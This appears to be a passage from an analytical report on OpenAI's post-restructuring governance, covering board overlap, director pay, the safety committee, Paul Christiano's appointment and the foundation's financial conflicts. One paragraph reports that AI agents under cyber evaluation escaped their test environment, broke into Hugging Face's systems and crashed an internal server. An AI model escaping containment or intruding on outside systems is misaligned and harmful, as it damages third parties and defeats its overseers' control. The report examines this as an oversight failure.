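The foundation's directors can replace the company's directors, but the two boards have nearly the same members. When the recapitalisation closed, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

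Directors' pay in the 2024 return is another sign of how closely the two sides were connected. Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo each received $140,000 that year as directors, all of it from organisations related to the nonprofit. The other outside directors' pay also came from related organisations, so the charity itself did not pay the people who supervised the business on its behalf. OpenAI still classed eight of its nine directors as independent, which may well satisfy the tax form's definition.

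Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. This was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, although the dismissal did not last. Kolter gave better evidence against Weissman's view in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. It is hard to tell whether the committee overruled the company on anything commercially important without knowing which models were delayed or for how long.

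In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The memorandum requires safety and security decisions like these to be based on the mission alone. Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and calls the company "potentially noncompliant" with that condition. But the known facts are as consistent with carelessness as with a preference for profit, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. It has said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

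The committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, the foundation's board could insist on the staff it reasonably needs, at the company's expense. If it has not done so, the weakness in oversight comes more from the directors' choices than from the legal terms.

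Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the conditions in September and found OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with another eight, for lack of evidence either way, and classed three as potentially breached. The group opposed the restructuring, so its doubts are less informative than its presumptions of compliance. These include the committee's right of approval over the company, because even a group critical of OpenAI couldn't establish whether the contract granting that right was in force.

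The same month, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He seems to meet Delaware's condition that two foundation directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. It is less clear whether he meets California's, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit. He counts if "current" means anyone on the board at the deadline, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

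His independence may matter more than the wording. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Having published this, he is unlikely to approve whatever the company proposes. But directors who sit on both boards outnumber him and Kolter, and they decide whom to appoint and remove.

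The missing word "safely" in the 2024 mission statement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because further down the same return OpenAI still described its goal as AI that "safely benefits humanity". The memorandum also ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, regardless of the wording on the tax form. Delaware's attorney general described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

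### Money, mission and who answers to whom

OpenAI has argued that keeping both equity and control lets the foundation do more philanthropy as the company succeeds, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. If the company doubles in value and issues no new shares, the foundation's stake grows by another $140 billion, far more than it could likely raise from donors. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks.

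The same arithmetic gives the foundation a reason to be lenient with the company. If the safety committee stopped an important release and the shares fell by 10%, the foundation would lose $14 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The warrant adds to the pressure because it pays off only if the shares rise tenfold within 15 years. The mission-only rule should prevent the committee from weighing such losses, because the foundation is a shareholder. But a director could sincerely believe that a larger endowment serves the mission, and the memorandum does not settle whether that argument is allowed.

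The charity also risks paying for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. Such grants can do good and still save the company money.

The foundation could reduce these conflicts by selling its ordinary shares. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that it could sell the entire 26% and still control the board through its Class N shares. They present this as a danger to investors, because the body controlling the company could have no money at stake. But a sale could also benefit the charity by spreading its wealth beyond a single company and allowing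 its safety committee to stop a release without shrinking the endowment.

Jesse Fried's complaint, that the old board's directors answered to nobody, is the opposite of Weissman's. The new structure gives investors only a limited remedy. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If that means two-thirds of all shares and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. If the foundation sold its stake, directors would be easier to remove, but the foundation would still choose their replacements.

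Fried and Weissman can't both be right about the same board at the same time, but the legal terms allow either to be right. If the foundation's directors are in effect the company's directors, the mission poses little risk to investors. If the foundation fills its board with people like Christiano, the mission gets real protection, and investors depend on directors they did not choose and could not easily remove.

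The balance could shift again if OpenAI sells shares to the public, and it has begun the paperwork to do so. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has asked US securities regulators to make OpenAI disclose, before any sale, how the foundation might use its power. They report that California's attorney general, in reply to a public records request, confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.
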